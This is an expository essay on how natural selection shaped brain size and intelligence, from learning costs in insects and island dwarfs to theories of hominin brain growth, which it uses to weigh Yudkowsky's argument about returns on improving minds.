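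But better learning does not always bring large disadvantages. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning that lived as long as ordinary wasps, stored as much fat and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their learning ability drifted back towards the original level once the breeders stopped selecting for it. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* cites a study in which grasshoppers that learned better also grew faster.

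An animal can also die sooner yet be fitter because it leaves more offspring. *The quick are the dead* mentions an experiment in which male worms bred for better learning about smells were less active and died sooner but fathered more offspring, so they may have been fitter overall. The paper itself studied pheasants released into the wild, and found that birds that had been slower to unlearn an old association and learn its reverse survived longer. A bird that readily abandons an old association may make more mistakes if that association is usually still right.

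### Brains that shrank

Natural selection does not always favour intelligence. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that fruit flies became worse at learning as they adapted to poor food over many generations. Their learning declined because other ways of coping with hunger benefited them more, even though nobody had selected for worse learning.

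Something similar may have happened to mammals on islands. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca and Minorca for millions of years with little food and no large predators. Its brain was roughly half the size expected for an animal of its weight. Extinct dwarf hippopotamuses on Madagascar also had brains up to about 30% smaller than they would have had if they were simply scaled-down versions of their mainland relatives. On an island without predators, an animal gains less from quick senses and good judgement, and the energy a larger brain would use can go into reproduction or surviving the dry season.

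It is hard to decide what brain size to expect in an island dwarf. Relative to body weight, brains are larger in small mammal species than in large ones, and larger in young mammals than in adults. Researchers who compare a dwarf with other species of its size can therefore reach a different answer from those who compare it with a young animal of its ancestral species. Islands also do not always shrink brains. The dwarf elephants of Sicily, which stood about a metre tall, had large brains for their bodies. Where a brain did shrink, the animal may have lost some sight or smell rather than any general ability to solve problems.

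The most famous case is *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin whose remains archaeologists found in 2003 in Liang Bua cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The best-preserved adult was a little over a metre tall and had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's and less than a third of the average for living people. Some scientists argued at first that the skeleton belonged to a modern human with a disorder that stunts brain growth. Several finds made that unlikely, including primitive wrist bones, remains of other small individuals, and a small jaw and teeth about 700,000 years old from another site on the island.

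That leaves two main accounts of its ancestry. If *Homo floresiensis* came from *Homo erectus*, which typically had a brain of around 900 cubic centimetres, then a hominin lineage lost about half of its brain. If it came from an earlier and smaller hominin that left Africa with a brain of perhaps 600 cubic centimetres, the loss was much smaller. In the first case, selection, or possibly chance in a small population, would have reversed the trend that the argument from human dominance depends on. But the cave also contained stone tools, so these hominins apparently still made them, which is one more reason not to infer intelligence directly from brain size.

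### Where larger brains pay

There is also substantial evidence that natural selection can favour intelligence. Kotrschal and colleagues review comparisons between species in the introduction to their predation experiment. Bird species with large brains survive better in the wild and are better at colonising cities. When people introduce mammals, birds or reptiles to new places, species with large brains are more likely to establish themselves, though this is not true of fishes. A common explanation, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, is that an animal that can work out a new response to an unfamiliar food or danger is less likely to die from it.

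These are correlations, and large-brained species differ from small-brained ones in other ways. For example, they tend to live longer, which could help a small founding population survive a few bad years. Still, the same pattern in three groups of vertebrates is hard to dismiss, and the guppy experiment shows that a larger brain can improve survival within a species.

The hypothesis also gives a reason why the benefit varies. If the food supply never changes, an inherited habit takes less effort than working out what to eat. If it changes too fast, what an animal learns is out of date before it can use it. Learning is therefore most useful when the food supply changes at a moderate rate. This is compatible with the calculations in *A model for brain life history evolution*, in which selection favours a larger brain when getting food is difficult, depends steeply on skill, and needs skills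 that take the brain a lot of energy to maintain.

Sophisticated problem solving has also evolved more than once. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and some parrots can open a series of different locks to reach food. Their last common ancestor with apes lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds solve these problems without the layered cortex that mammals have. Dolphins can learn to follow instructions that depend on word order. Octopuses explore, open containers and remember how they did it. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system.

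These cases are useful evidence because they avoid a bias in the human one. Only an intelligent species can ask how intelligence evolved, so people would find themselves in a lineage that became intelligent even if this almost never happened. That does not guarantee that crows or octopuses would be clever too. The number of independent origins is uncertain, since parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, are close relatives and may have inherited some of the same advantages. Even so, apes are not the only animals in which selection has favoured flexible problem solving.

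It is much less clear that natural selection keeps favouring better problem solving, because the value of more intelligence depends on an animal's other traits. Some relatives of today's dolphins had large brains for their bodies about 15 million years ago, but none of their descendants has built anything like a civilisation. Dolphins have no hands, so a better idea for a tool is of little use to them. Octopuses have eight flexible arms, but most live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little time to use what they learn and no chance to pass it on to their young.

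### Why selection stops

A small calculation shows why all this does not imply that intelligence has diminishing returns. People sometimes infer that it does, reasoning that evolution would have produced more intelligence if more were useful.

Suppose each added unit of brain raises an animal's number of surviving offspring by 4%, however many units it already has. Suppose also that feeding x units lowers that number by 0.5x² percent, because each unit is harder to feed than the last. The net gain is 4x − 0.5x² percent, which is highest at four units, where it comes to 8%. A fifth unit would bring the same benefit as the others but reduce the net gain to 7.5%, so selection stops at four. If richer food halves the losses from feeding the brain, selection stops at eight units instead, even though the benefit of each unit has not changed.

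So the level at which a species' intelligence settles depends on the resources brains need in that species, as well as on what brains can do. That level alone doesn't show whether more intelligence stopped being useful or began to need too many resources. This limits what critics can conclude from the fitness objection. It rules out a general drive towards intelligence, and selection acted against intelligence in the flies and perhaps in the island mammals. But it gives no reason to think that a somewhat better mind would be useless, or very hard to build, if someone else supplied the resources.

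*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes this point about machines. An engineer does not have to fit a computer through a birth canal or shrink its gut to free energy for its processor. Machines have constraints of their own, however. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks what evidence there is that applying intelligence has enormous advantages over evolutionary discovery once those constraints are taken into account. We cannot get that evidence from the biology of brains.

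The objection is also compatible with exceptions among animals. In the calculation above, the benefit of each added unit stays at 4% however intelligent the neighbours are. In a feedback loop like the one in the argument's third step, the benefit rises as rivals become more intelligent, which raises the level at which selection stops favouring more intelligence. Selection could then continue to favour it for as long as the benefit of the next unit exceeded its drawbacks.

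## Did a feedback loop drive the growth of the human brain?

About three million years ago, *Australopithecus* had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. Modern humans have brains about three times as large, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The hominins' surroundings alone don't easily explain this growth. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) point out in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* that many other species hunted, lived on savannas and went through the same changes of climate without becoming nearly as intelligent. Something peculiar to hominins seems to have been involved. Sterelny (2007) argues in *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction* that it was their own effect on their environment, because later hominins evolved in response to conditions that earlier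 ones had created.

This idea leads to theories of runaway selection, in which the spread of a trait strengthens the selection for more of it. Charles Darwin proposed one in 1871, in which clever apes began to use tools and tools then made cleverness more valuable. The dates do not fit well. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* reports that hominins walked upright for more than two million years before their brains changed much, and used tools for at least a million years before their brains grew. If tools and intelligence reinforced each other, something else must have held the process back. A runaway theory therefore has to explain why the growth started when it did and why it eventually stopped, as well as the feedback itself.

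### Outwitting prey and plants

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that hominins evolved to live by reasoning, a way of life they called the cognitive niche. Animals and plants protect themselves with speed, shells, thorns and poisons, which took many generations to evolve. A hunter who understands cause and effect can devise an ambush or a snare in an afternoon, and someone can work out that soaking or cooking a root removes its poison. Neither the prey nor the plant can evolve a new defense in time.

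The psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in 2010 and gave it a clearer feedback loop. In his version, practical know-how, cooperation and language each make the other two more valuable. Someone who explains a hunting trick to a friend can still use it, so language makes knowledge more valuable, and knowledge gives people something worth talking about. The loop began with an ape that already had grasping hands, lived in groups and ate some meat.

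The food supply limits this loop. Better reasoning helps while there is food that a band cannot yet reach, but once its hunters can catch most of the local animals, a better trap mainly makes the prey run out sooner. Prey also become cleverer in response very slowly, if at all, so hunting alone poses a fairly fixed problem. Flinn and colleagues add that language and the ability to work out what others are thinking do not look like adaptations for tracking prey or collecting fruit. Pinker's version partly avoids this objection because it includes dealings with other people.

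### Outwitting other people

The biologist Richard Alexander thought the human brain grew mainly because people had to cope with other people. In his account, which Flinn and colleagues defend, the trigger was what he called ecological dominance. Tools, and perhaps thrown weapons, gave hominins some protection from predators and hunger, so differences in survival and reproduction came to depend more on how they dealt with each other. Hominins became "their own principal hostile force of nature". Having no predators is not enough to cause this. Lions have none, but food shortages may still affect their evolution more than competition with other lions does.

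The feedback is an arms race between coalitions. A hominin who can predict what rivals will do and mentally rehearse responses wins more disputes and leaves more descendants. The next generation faces cleverer rivals, so the same ability is no longer enough to win.

Most arms races slow down when they reach an outside limit, as predators limit how bright male guppies become. Flinn and colleagues argue that social competition among hominins had no such limit, because small bands could always join larger alliances. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* accepts that the energy a brain uses may limit its size, but argues that its organisation could keep growing more complex indefinitely.

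This seems too optimistic. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that living in a group can also make thinking less necessary, since companions can reduce uncertainty as well as create it. A hominin does not have to remember where the water is if a reliable ally knows. The theory is also difficult to test. Nobody can date when rivals began to matter more than predators, and *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* acknowledges the criticism that the model lacks concrete empirical support. It proposes testing the model in today's small-scale societies. If social skill makes no difference there to how many descendants people and their relatives leave, the theory is wrong.

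### Learning from other people

In the cultural loop, the brain grows because more and more is worth learning. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated this loop in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The team included Henrich, whose account of cumulative culture the paper extends. They started with 50 groups of ten simple individuals, whose brains could each hold a limited amount of useful knowledge. Individuals could learn by themselves, copy their parent or, later in childhood, copy someone else in the group. The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, which roughly matches the five to six million years since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

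Larger brains raised the risk of dying before reproducing. For an individual with a brain of size b and no knowledge, the risk was b²/10,000, so doubling the size from 25 to 50 raised it from about 6% to 25%, and at size 100 no such individual survived to reproduce. Knowledge lowered the risk, raised the individual's chance of having offspring, and let the group support more members.

The loop starts once individuals who learn by themselves have built up knowledge worth copying. Good copiers then do better than good inventors, and selection favours brains that can copy and store more. Individuals with such brains preserve more knowledge and improve it by accident, which gives the next generation more to learn. The loop works even if neighbours can copy an inventor's trap without meeting the energy needs of an inventor's brain, because selection favours the copying itself.

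The runaway appeared only under a narrow range of conditions. Copying had to be accurate, and there had to be something worth copying. Social learning was also more likely to take hold when births were not concentrated among a few very successful individuals. The range was wider when the simulation began with individuals who already copied each other. The narrow range could help explain why only one lineage took this path.

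The simulation assumes that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge increases fitness. Its fit to real primates is mixed. Among simulated species that relied mainly on copying, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, while estimates for living primates range from 0.48 to 0.61. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period was only 0.17, compared with 0.61 in primates, although the simulation used a rough stand-in for the juvenile period. A separate simulation in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also produced a runaway, which was more likely when some copied behaviours helped the copier and others helped the whole group. The two simulations show only that the loop is possible.

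According to the team, if a species depends on copying and its copying becomes less accurate or the knowledge disappears, selection favours smaller brains again. This reversal could eventually help to test the feedback-loop idea.

### Choosing clever mates

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that much of human intelligence evolved for courtship, as the peacock's tail did. His argument relies on a feedback loop that Ronald Fisher described in 1930. If some females prefer males who talk amusingly, their children tend to inherit the preference from their mother and the talent from their father, so the genes for both end up in the same individuals. When amusing sons leave many offspring, they spread the preference as well as the talent, and the next generation of males faces choosier females. In animals, the process normally stops when the trait reduces survival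 too much.

The trigger is the weakest part of the theory. Flinn and colleagues agree that mate choice probably mattered but ask why only hominins came to prefer such elaborate mental displays, and Miller's suggestion of a chance mutation in sexual preferences does not really answer them. They also note that men and women do not differ in overall intelligence, whereas peacocks have much larger tails than peahens. A possible reply is that both sexes choose in humans, because both help raise the children. This fits the lack of a difference, but no one is sure what would then have stopped the process. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* suggests that people might have become so choosy that hardly anyone was good enough.

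*The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues for the theory on the grounds that human intelligence far exceeds what life on a savanna requires. This is a reasonable argument against a purely ecological explanation, but it does not favour mate choice over rivalry or culture, either of which could have the same effect.

### Being good and being better

These loops differ in whether they reward solving a problem well or only solving it better than others do. A hominin who invents a good snare catches more hares, and if everyone learns to make one, everyone eats better until hares become scarce. In contests for status or mates, an improvement helps only while rivals lack it.

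Suppose two hominins divide every carcass in proportion to their cunning. If both score 100, each gets half. If one has a child who scores 110, that child will get 110/210, or 52.4%, against a rival who scores 100, which is nearly 5% more meat. Once the whole population scores 110, everyone gets half again, and a child needs to score 121 to gain the same advantage. After seven rounds, cunning has almost doubled, but each share of meat is the same size as at the start. If each round also adds 1% to the food an individual needs, everyone ends up hungrier.

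Such a contest can select strongly for larger brains over a long period, even if they barely help with hunting, toolmaking or survival. We therefore can't tell from the size of a hominin's brain how much practical ability came with it. This matters for the argument from human dominance, because prolonged selection for larger brains does not necessarily produce a long series of useful improvements.

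Rivalry between people may also have improved practical skills. Flinn and colleagues believe that it favoured general abilities, such as working memory and mentally rehearsing possible futures, which would help someone plan a hunt too. A band that wins a war because it is better organised may also be better at finding food. But these practical gains would be side effects, so their size need not match the strength of the selection.

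The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues includes both kinds of reward. Knowledge helps the whole group grow, but births also go disproportionately to members who know more. When this competition for births was very strong, brains at first grew faster. The populations then filled up with similar, large-brained individuals who learned alone. Because these individuals varied too little in their tendency to copy, the populations could not switch to building on shared knowledge and were more likely to die out.

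### A model with measured energy needs

Most models of these loops show only that larger brains would evolve, not how large. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to predict actual sizes in kilograms. Their model follows a female from birth as she divides her energy between her brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. It uses measurements of how much energy each needs. Her brain acquires skills, and the skills bring in more energy.

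She gets her energy by solving four kinds of problem. In ecological problems she faces the environment alone, for example when she forages, and in cooperative ones she faces it with a partner. The other two kinds are contests, in which she competes either alone against another individual or with a partner against another pair. The mix that best reproduced modern human brains and bodies was 60% ecological problems, 30% cooperative ones and 10% contests between pairs, with no one-on-one contests.

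These percentages describe the mix of problems she faces and don't measure how much each type contributed to brain growth. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, because partners can rely on each other's skills and save energy. The model reproduces the larger brains of Neanderthals with 80% ecological problems and only 20% cooperative ones. Competition between individuals produces arms races, but these don't lead to stable brains of human size because brains use so much energy. That counts against Alexander's loop, although the model leaves out much of social life, including any explicit management of relationships.

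Difficult foraging was not enough either. In the model, human-sized brains also required weakly diminishing returns of learning, meaning that foragers who were already skilled kept benefiting from learning more. This might happen in a community with a large stock of knowledge. González-Forero therefore told AFP, in *How human brains became so big* (2018), that the combination of a hard environment and culture produced the human brain.

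But the model does not include culture. The returns from learning are set at the start of each run and do not improve as brains grow, so the model cannot show whether brains and culture reinforced each other. In a sense it shows that they did not need to, because human-sized brains evolve in the model under the right conditions even if those conditions never change. Something still has to create those conditions, and growing culture is an obvious candidate.

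The good match to adult humans is also weaker evidence than it appears. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) explain in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that the researchers searched for a mix of problems that gave the right adult brain and body sizes, which meant adjusting three numbers to match two. More impressively, the model gets much of the timing of human childhood and adolescence roughly right, but the researchers had also set several other values by hand to fit human growth.

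### Growth without direct selection

A trait can grow because selection acts on a different trait. Suppose a farmer breeds only from the hens that lay the heaviest eggs and ignores the size of the hens. If some of the genes for heavy eggs also make hens larger, the hens will become larger over generations too. Geneticists call such traits genetically correlated.

In the two-trait version of the breeder's equation, the change in brain size per generation is the genetic variance in brain size times the selection on brain size, plus the genetic covariance between brain size and fertility times the selection on fertility. If the selection on brain size is zero, the covariance is 0.5 and the selection on fertility is 0.2, brain size still rises by 0.1 units per generation. If the covariance is −0.5 instead, brain size falls by the same amount.

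*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a more general form of this idea and found that selection in the model was acting on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries. A larger brain brings in more energy, which allows a female to grow more follicles later on. When foraging is hard and learning remains useful, mutations that enlarge the brain therefore tend to increase the number of follicles, and brain size triples as a by-product of selection for follicles. When the simulation starts with small-bodied ancestors, the correlation can turn negative and brain size collapses.

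This result follows largely from how the model defines its terms, and it doesn't mean that intelligence was irrelevant. In the model, every individual has the same chance of surviving from year to year, and fertility depends directly only on follicles, so no other trait can be under direct selection. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that this is perhaps trivial in hindsight. If the calculation also counts indirect effects, a larger brain generally raised fitness in the early stages, when brains were about the size of *Homo habilis*'s, but slightly lowered it by the time they reached the size of *Homo sapiens*'s. So intelligence did help, by bringing in food. In the real world, it might also have helped people survive predators, which the model does not allow.

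The brain and the testis use many of the same genes, which gives some outside support for a genetic link. But shared genes do not show that the correlation had the right sign or strength in hominins. Some of the model's predicted histories are also unrealistic. The brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles, and *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size much earlier than the fossils suggest. The model is best taken as a warning that brains could have grown because of how bodies develop, without selection acting directly on brain size.

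### Does the fossil record look like a runaway?

If a loop drove brain growth, growth should have sped up as brains became larger. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) looked for this acceleration in measurements of 285 fossil braincases. Many fossils are hard to date or assign to a species, so they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, with 1,000 possible family trees.

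Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew gradually within species, rather than in jumps when new species appeared. The growth was faster in later species, ranging from a slight upward trend in early hominins such as *Australopithecus africanus* to the steepest trend in Neanderthals. They say this is consistent with feedback between brains and social life, culture, technology or language. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that models with acceleration fit the hominin data better than those without it.

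A feedback loop would make brain growth accelerate, but so could other causes, such as better food or a less stable climate. The analysis also lacked a body weight from the same individual for 184 of the 285 braincases. The team drew plausible weights from other fossils of the same species, and a different method of filling the gaps gave the same result. If Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were both growing larger brains in separate lineages, either similar loops were running in parallel or a common cause was affecting both.

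Other researchers see a less regular pattern. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossils into periods of 100,000 years and found little change in brain size from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change again until about 700,000, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also finds repeated standstills, and argues that social or other processes within species should have produced smoother growth. The disagreement may partly reflect method, because pooling fossils from different species can hide a trend within each one. But if the second standstill was real, a simple runaway feedback loop cannot explain it, because growth with nothing to hold it back would not have paused for 800,000 years.

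The growth was also very slow compared with what selection can do. Brain size tripled in three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years, which is an increase of less than a thousandth of one percent per generation. At that rate, it would take more than 9,000 generations to produce the 9% difference in brain size that guppy breeders achieved in two. Gingerich finds that the typical change from one generation to the next was about as large as in modern field studies of other animals, so most of these changes must have cancelled each other out. If there was a feedback loop, it was close to a standstill most of the time, with the advantages of a larger brain only just exceeding the disadvantages.

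Even among late hominins, not every lineage evolved a large brain. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa while Neanderthals lived in Eurasia, had a brain of only 465 to 610 cubic centimetres.

### Why a runaway stops

A feedback loop can multiply the brain's final size without making it grow forever. The animal in the earlier example gains 4% more surviving offspring from each unit of brain but loses steadily more by feeding each additional one, so selection stops enlarging its brain at four units. If rivalry makes each unit worth a further c percent for every unit that the average rival has, selection stops at 4/(1 − c) units, which is eight if c is 0.5 and forty if c is 0.9. Growth continues without limit only if c is one or more, just as a chain of fissions does when k reaches one.

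Even then, growth continues only if the disadvantages keep rising at the same steady rate, which they don't in a real body. Each small increase in head size may make birth only a little harder, until the head no longer fits through the birth canal. A brain that needs more food than its owner can find is fatal, however clever the owner's rivals are. Any loop of this kind stops once the disadvantages begin to rise faster than the advantages.

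Human brains have become somewhat smaller since the late Stone Age, when they averaged 1,499 millilitres according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. No one knows why. The rivalry loop does not easily explain the decline, since farming put people in larger and more crowded groups, where outwitting others should have mattered at least as much as before. The decline is easier to reconcile with the cultural loop because, as Muthukrishna and colleagues point out, knowledge can keep growing after brains have reached their limit if people divide it among specialists, teach it more accurately and spend longer learning it.

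## Does the fossil record show steady returns on improving minds?

The fourth step of the argument from human dominance is that minds did not become much harder to improve as they became more capable. Fossils show how large a brain was, but not how hard it was for evolution to find each improvement. Yudkowsky tries to infer this difficulty from the growth of hominin brains. He supports his answer with the lack of any close competitor to humans and the mathematics of how mutations spread.

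### Why better brains could have shrunk

An animal has limited energy to divide among its organs. If it would leave more descendants by using slightly less energy on its brain and slightly more on its immune system, selection gradually shifts energy from the brain to the immune system. The shift stops when a little more energy would add about as much fitness in either place. Brain size is therefore a clue to how much a little extra brain tissue would add to fitness.

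Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a mutation let a hominin's brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If the hominin can already outwit any deer, and further thinking brings in no more meat, selection will favour a smaller brain. The brain may also shrink if one part of it is a bottleneck. Yudkowsky compares this to making meals of a bun and a hot dog. Each bun takes one unit of effort. The first hot dog also takes one unit, and each one after that takes one unit more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 9 + 45 = 54 units. A machine that makes free buns saves nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so the saving is not enough for a tenth meal.

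Hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky concludes from this that improvements in how brains worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He compares this to lighting. More efficient bulbs can reduce a household's electricity bill, but the bill may rise if cheaper light leads people to light rooms they used to leave dark. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

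The animal in the earlier example gained 4% more surviving offspring from each unit of brain and lost 0.5x² percent by feeding x units, so its brain settled at four units. Suppose a better design doubles the amount of thinking each unit does. If the extra thinking is just as useful, each unit now adds 8% and the brain settles at eight units. If the animal has no use for extra thinking, two units are enough and the brain halves.

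But returns can diminish without making the brain shrink. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the amount of thinking adds the same amount of fitness. A better design then adds the same fitness at every brain size, so the best size does not change. If returns diminish more slowly, better designs make brains grow. For example, if the benefit rises with the square root of the amount of thinking, and a brain of a given size is as hard to feed as before, a 27-fold improvement in design would triple the brain's size. With constant returns, a threefold improvement would be enough.

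If brain design was improving, the growth of hominin brains is evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but it cannot show whether returns were steady or moderately diminishing. Yudkowsky accepts that this growth gives little quantitative information. In *New report*, the post announcing his paper, he describes it as evidence that the marginal fitness returns on brain size rose, not as a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain produces.

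He also uses brain size against the idea that equal steps in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees', not a hundred times. This rules out extreme versions of the idea, but a fourfold increase is still two doublings. If each doubling adds one step of intelligence, humans are two steps above chimpanzees, and no one has a scale of intelligence that could show whether two steps are too few to account for the difference between them.

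### Size or design?

Yudkowsky's interpretation of brain growth depends on assuming that the brain's design improved. He thinks design accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, he would expect it to have happened much sooner.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives more credit to brain size. Her laboratory developed a method for counting neurons that turns preserved brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, which researchers count in small samples and stain to identify the neurons. Herculano-Houzel used this method in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) to challenge the belief that the human brain has an exceptional design. It has about 86 billion neurons, not the often-quoted 100 billion. The cerebral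 cortex contains about 19% of them, much the same share as in other mammals, according to *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Yudkowsky's paper.

Primates fit more neurons into a given volume of brain than most mammals do, and humans have the largest primate brain. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, report that gorilla and orangutan brains are about a third the size of a human's and follow the same scaling rules as other primate brains. They suggest that the human brain looks too large for its body partly because great apes evolved unusually large bodies.

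An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, so the total number is not what matters most either. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found that 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, where they may help with sensation and movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the elephant's brain, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex alone. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel attributes human ability to having more cortical neurons than any other animal.

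But neuron counts don't show how neurons connect, and researchers disagree about how much the brain's layout changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. A later study of neuron numbers, covered in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), found that the prefrontal share had not expanded. *A Brain for Speech* partly reconciles these findings by proposing that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other areas for complex processing, while areas for basic sensation and movement changed less. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway argues in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* that reorganisation mattered at least as much as size.

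If Herculano-Houzel is right, adding neurons to an old design greatly increased intelligence. That would support the idea that more hardware can make minds much more intelligent, but it would weaken Yudkowsky's explanation of why brains grew. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy shortage that still limits the brains of other apes. In the earlier example, halving the losses from feeding the brain enlarges it from four units to eight, just as doubling its efficiency does. Better food could therefore have enlarged the brain even if its design did not improve.

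Part of Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds under this alternative, because easier access to energy would not have enlarged the brain of an animal that had no use for more thinking. The human brain's unusually large share of the body's energy also supports him. A richer diet could have fed larger muscles or more babies instead, so additional brain tissue must have benefited hominins greatly, whether because of a better design or something else in how they lived.

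Human brains have become smaller since the late Stone Age, which by the same reasoning suggests that the returns on brain tissue have levelled off. Difficult births do not fully explain the shrinkage, because Neanderthals may have had even larger brains than people today. Yudkowsky considers a recent levelling-off plausible. It would not mean people have become less intelligent, since a more efficient brain could do the same work with less tissue.

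### Why did no other species keep up?

Yudkowsky would also expect several species to be close behind the leader if improvements in intelligence had become much harder to evolve. Protolanguage has words but little grammar. If complex grammar had been far harder to evolve, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve protolanguage while hominins, who already had it, slowly acquired grammar. Instead, one species is far ahead. Yudkowsky contrasts this with poison, which huge numbers of species use, though none has taken over by being the most poisonous.

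The problem with this test is that chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as humans since the two lines split, so elapsed time alone cannot explain why only humans built cities. The two lines must have faced different selection, or one must have had better luck. Suppose ability rises with the square root of accumulated selection for it, so that returns diminish. A lineage with 100 units of selection then has an ability of 10, and one with 64 units has an ability of 8, which is 80% of the ability from 64% of the selection. But a lineage whose way of life does not reward more intelligence will not become more intelligent, however easy the next improvement would be.

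Humans also had close competitors until recently. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both had very large brains for their bodies, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that these evolved along different paths. Several hominin species were alive 100,000 years ago, some with brains as large as ours, so the survival of only one does not show that only one was successful. Yudkowsky can reply that all of them inherited the same early hominin improvements, so their existence does not explain why every other ape was so far behind.

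*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives another reason why the most intelligent species might have no equals. Human technology has caused mass extinctions and leaves little room for another species to live by making sophisticated tools. If the first species to become this intelligent usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet, even if such intelligence evolves easily. Poison differs from intelligence in this respect, because a snake's venom does not stop a frog from becoming poisonous.

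### How a mutation spreads

Yudkowsky's mathematical argument concerns a new mutation that gives its bearer a fitness advantage of s, so that the bearer leaves 1 + s times as many offspring as average. Two standard approximations from population genetics describe what happens to it:

chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s

time to spread, if it does ≈ 2 ln(N)/s generations

N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. The chance is low because a new mutation begins with one individual, who may leave no surviving offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. With a 3% advantage and ordinary random variation in the number of offspring, the mutation has about a 36% chance of disappearing in the first generation. Once many individuals have it, a few of them failing to reproduce by chance has little effect on its spread.

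The mutation then spreads in two phases. First, the number of copies grows exponentially from one until about half of the population has the mutation, which takes roughly ln(N)/s generations. Replacing the old version in the other half takes about as long again. For an advantage of s = 3% in a population of N = 500,000, the total is 2 × 13.12/0.03, or about 875 generations. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

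| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1.5% | 3% | 1,750 | 44,000 |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 875,000 | 22 million |

Halving the advantage halves the chance of spreading and doubles the time it takes. Population size matters much less, since a population ten times as large adds only about 18% to the time. Both formulas assume a small, constant advantage and a large population that mates at random. The formula for the chance of spreading fails for large advantages, since an advantage of 60% would give a 120% chance.

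Yudkowsky argues that these formulas make sharply diminishing returns unlikely. If later mutations had improved hominin fitness only very slightly, most would have disappeared and the rest would have taken too long to spread. In the last row of the table, where the advantage has fallen a thousandfold, a successful mutation needs more than three times as long to spread as the human line has existed. Since hominin brains kept changing, he thinks the mutations must have remained valuable.

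He also uses the formulas to explain why human brains still resemble those of chimpanzees. If mutation B is useful only to individuals who already have mutation A, selection can't do much for B until A is common. Six million years is about 240,000 generations, enough for roughly 270 mutations with a 3% advantage to spread through the population one after another. Mutations that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time. Strong selection could therefore have produced many separate adjustments to the brain, but not a complicated new organ in which each part depends on the others.

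### Fitness is not intelligence

The formulas set a minimum for a successful mutation's fitness advantage, but not for its effect on intelligence.

Suppose that one point of problem-solving ability initially raises a hominin's fitness by 1%, and that a typical useful mutation adds three points, giving it a 3% advantage. Later, because of competition for rank or mates, each point raises fitness by 3%, but a typical useful mutation adds only one point. Its advantage is still 3%, so the formulas still give it a 6% chance of spreading and predict that it takes 875 generations to do so, even though it improves intelligence by only a third as much.

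Yudkowsky partly concedes this. If people choose whichever mate seems even slightly cleverer, a tiny cognitive gain can bring a large reproductive reward. A machine working out how proteins fold would get no such reward for being slightly better than its rivals, so he says any such selection should lower our estimate of the gains that carry over to machines. But he thinks only a "baroque" interpretation of the evidence could make the human record show diminishing returns. This seems too confident, because several leading theories of brain growth rely on rivalry between hominins.

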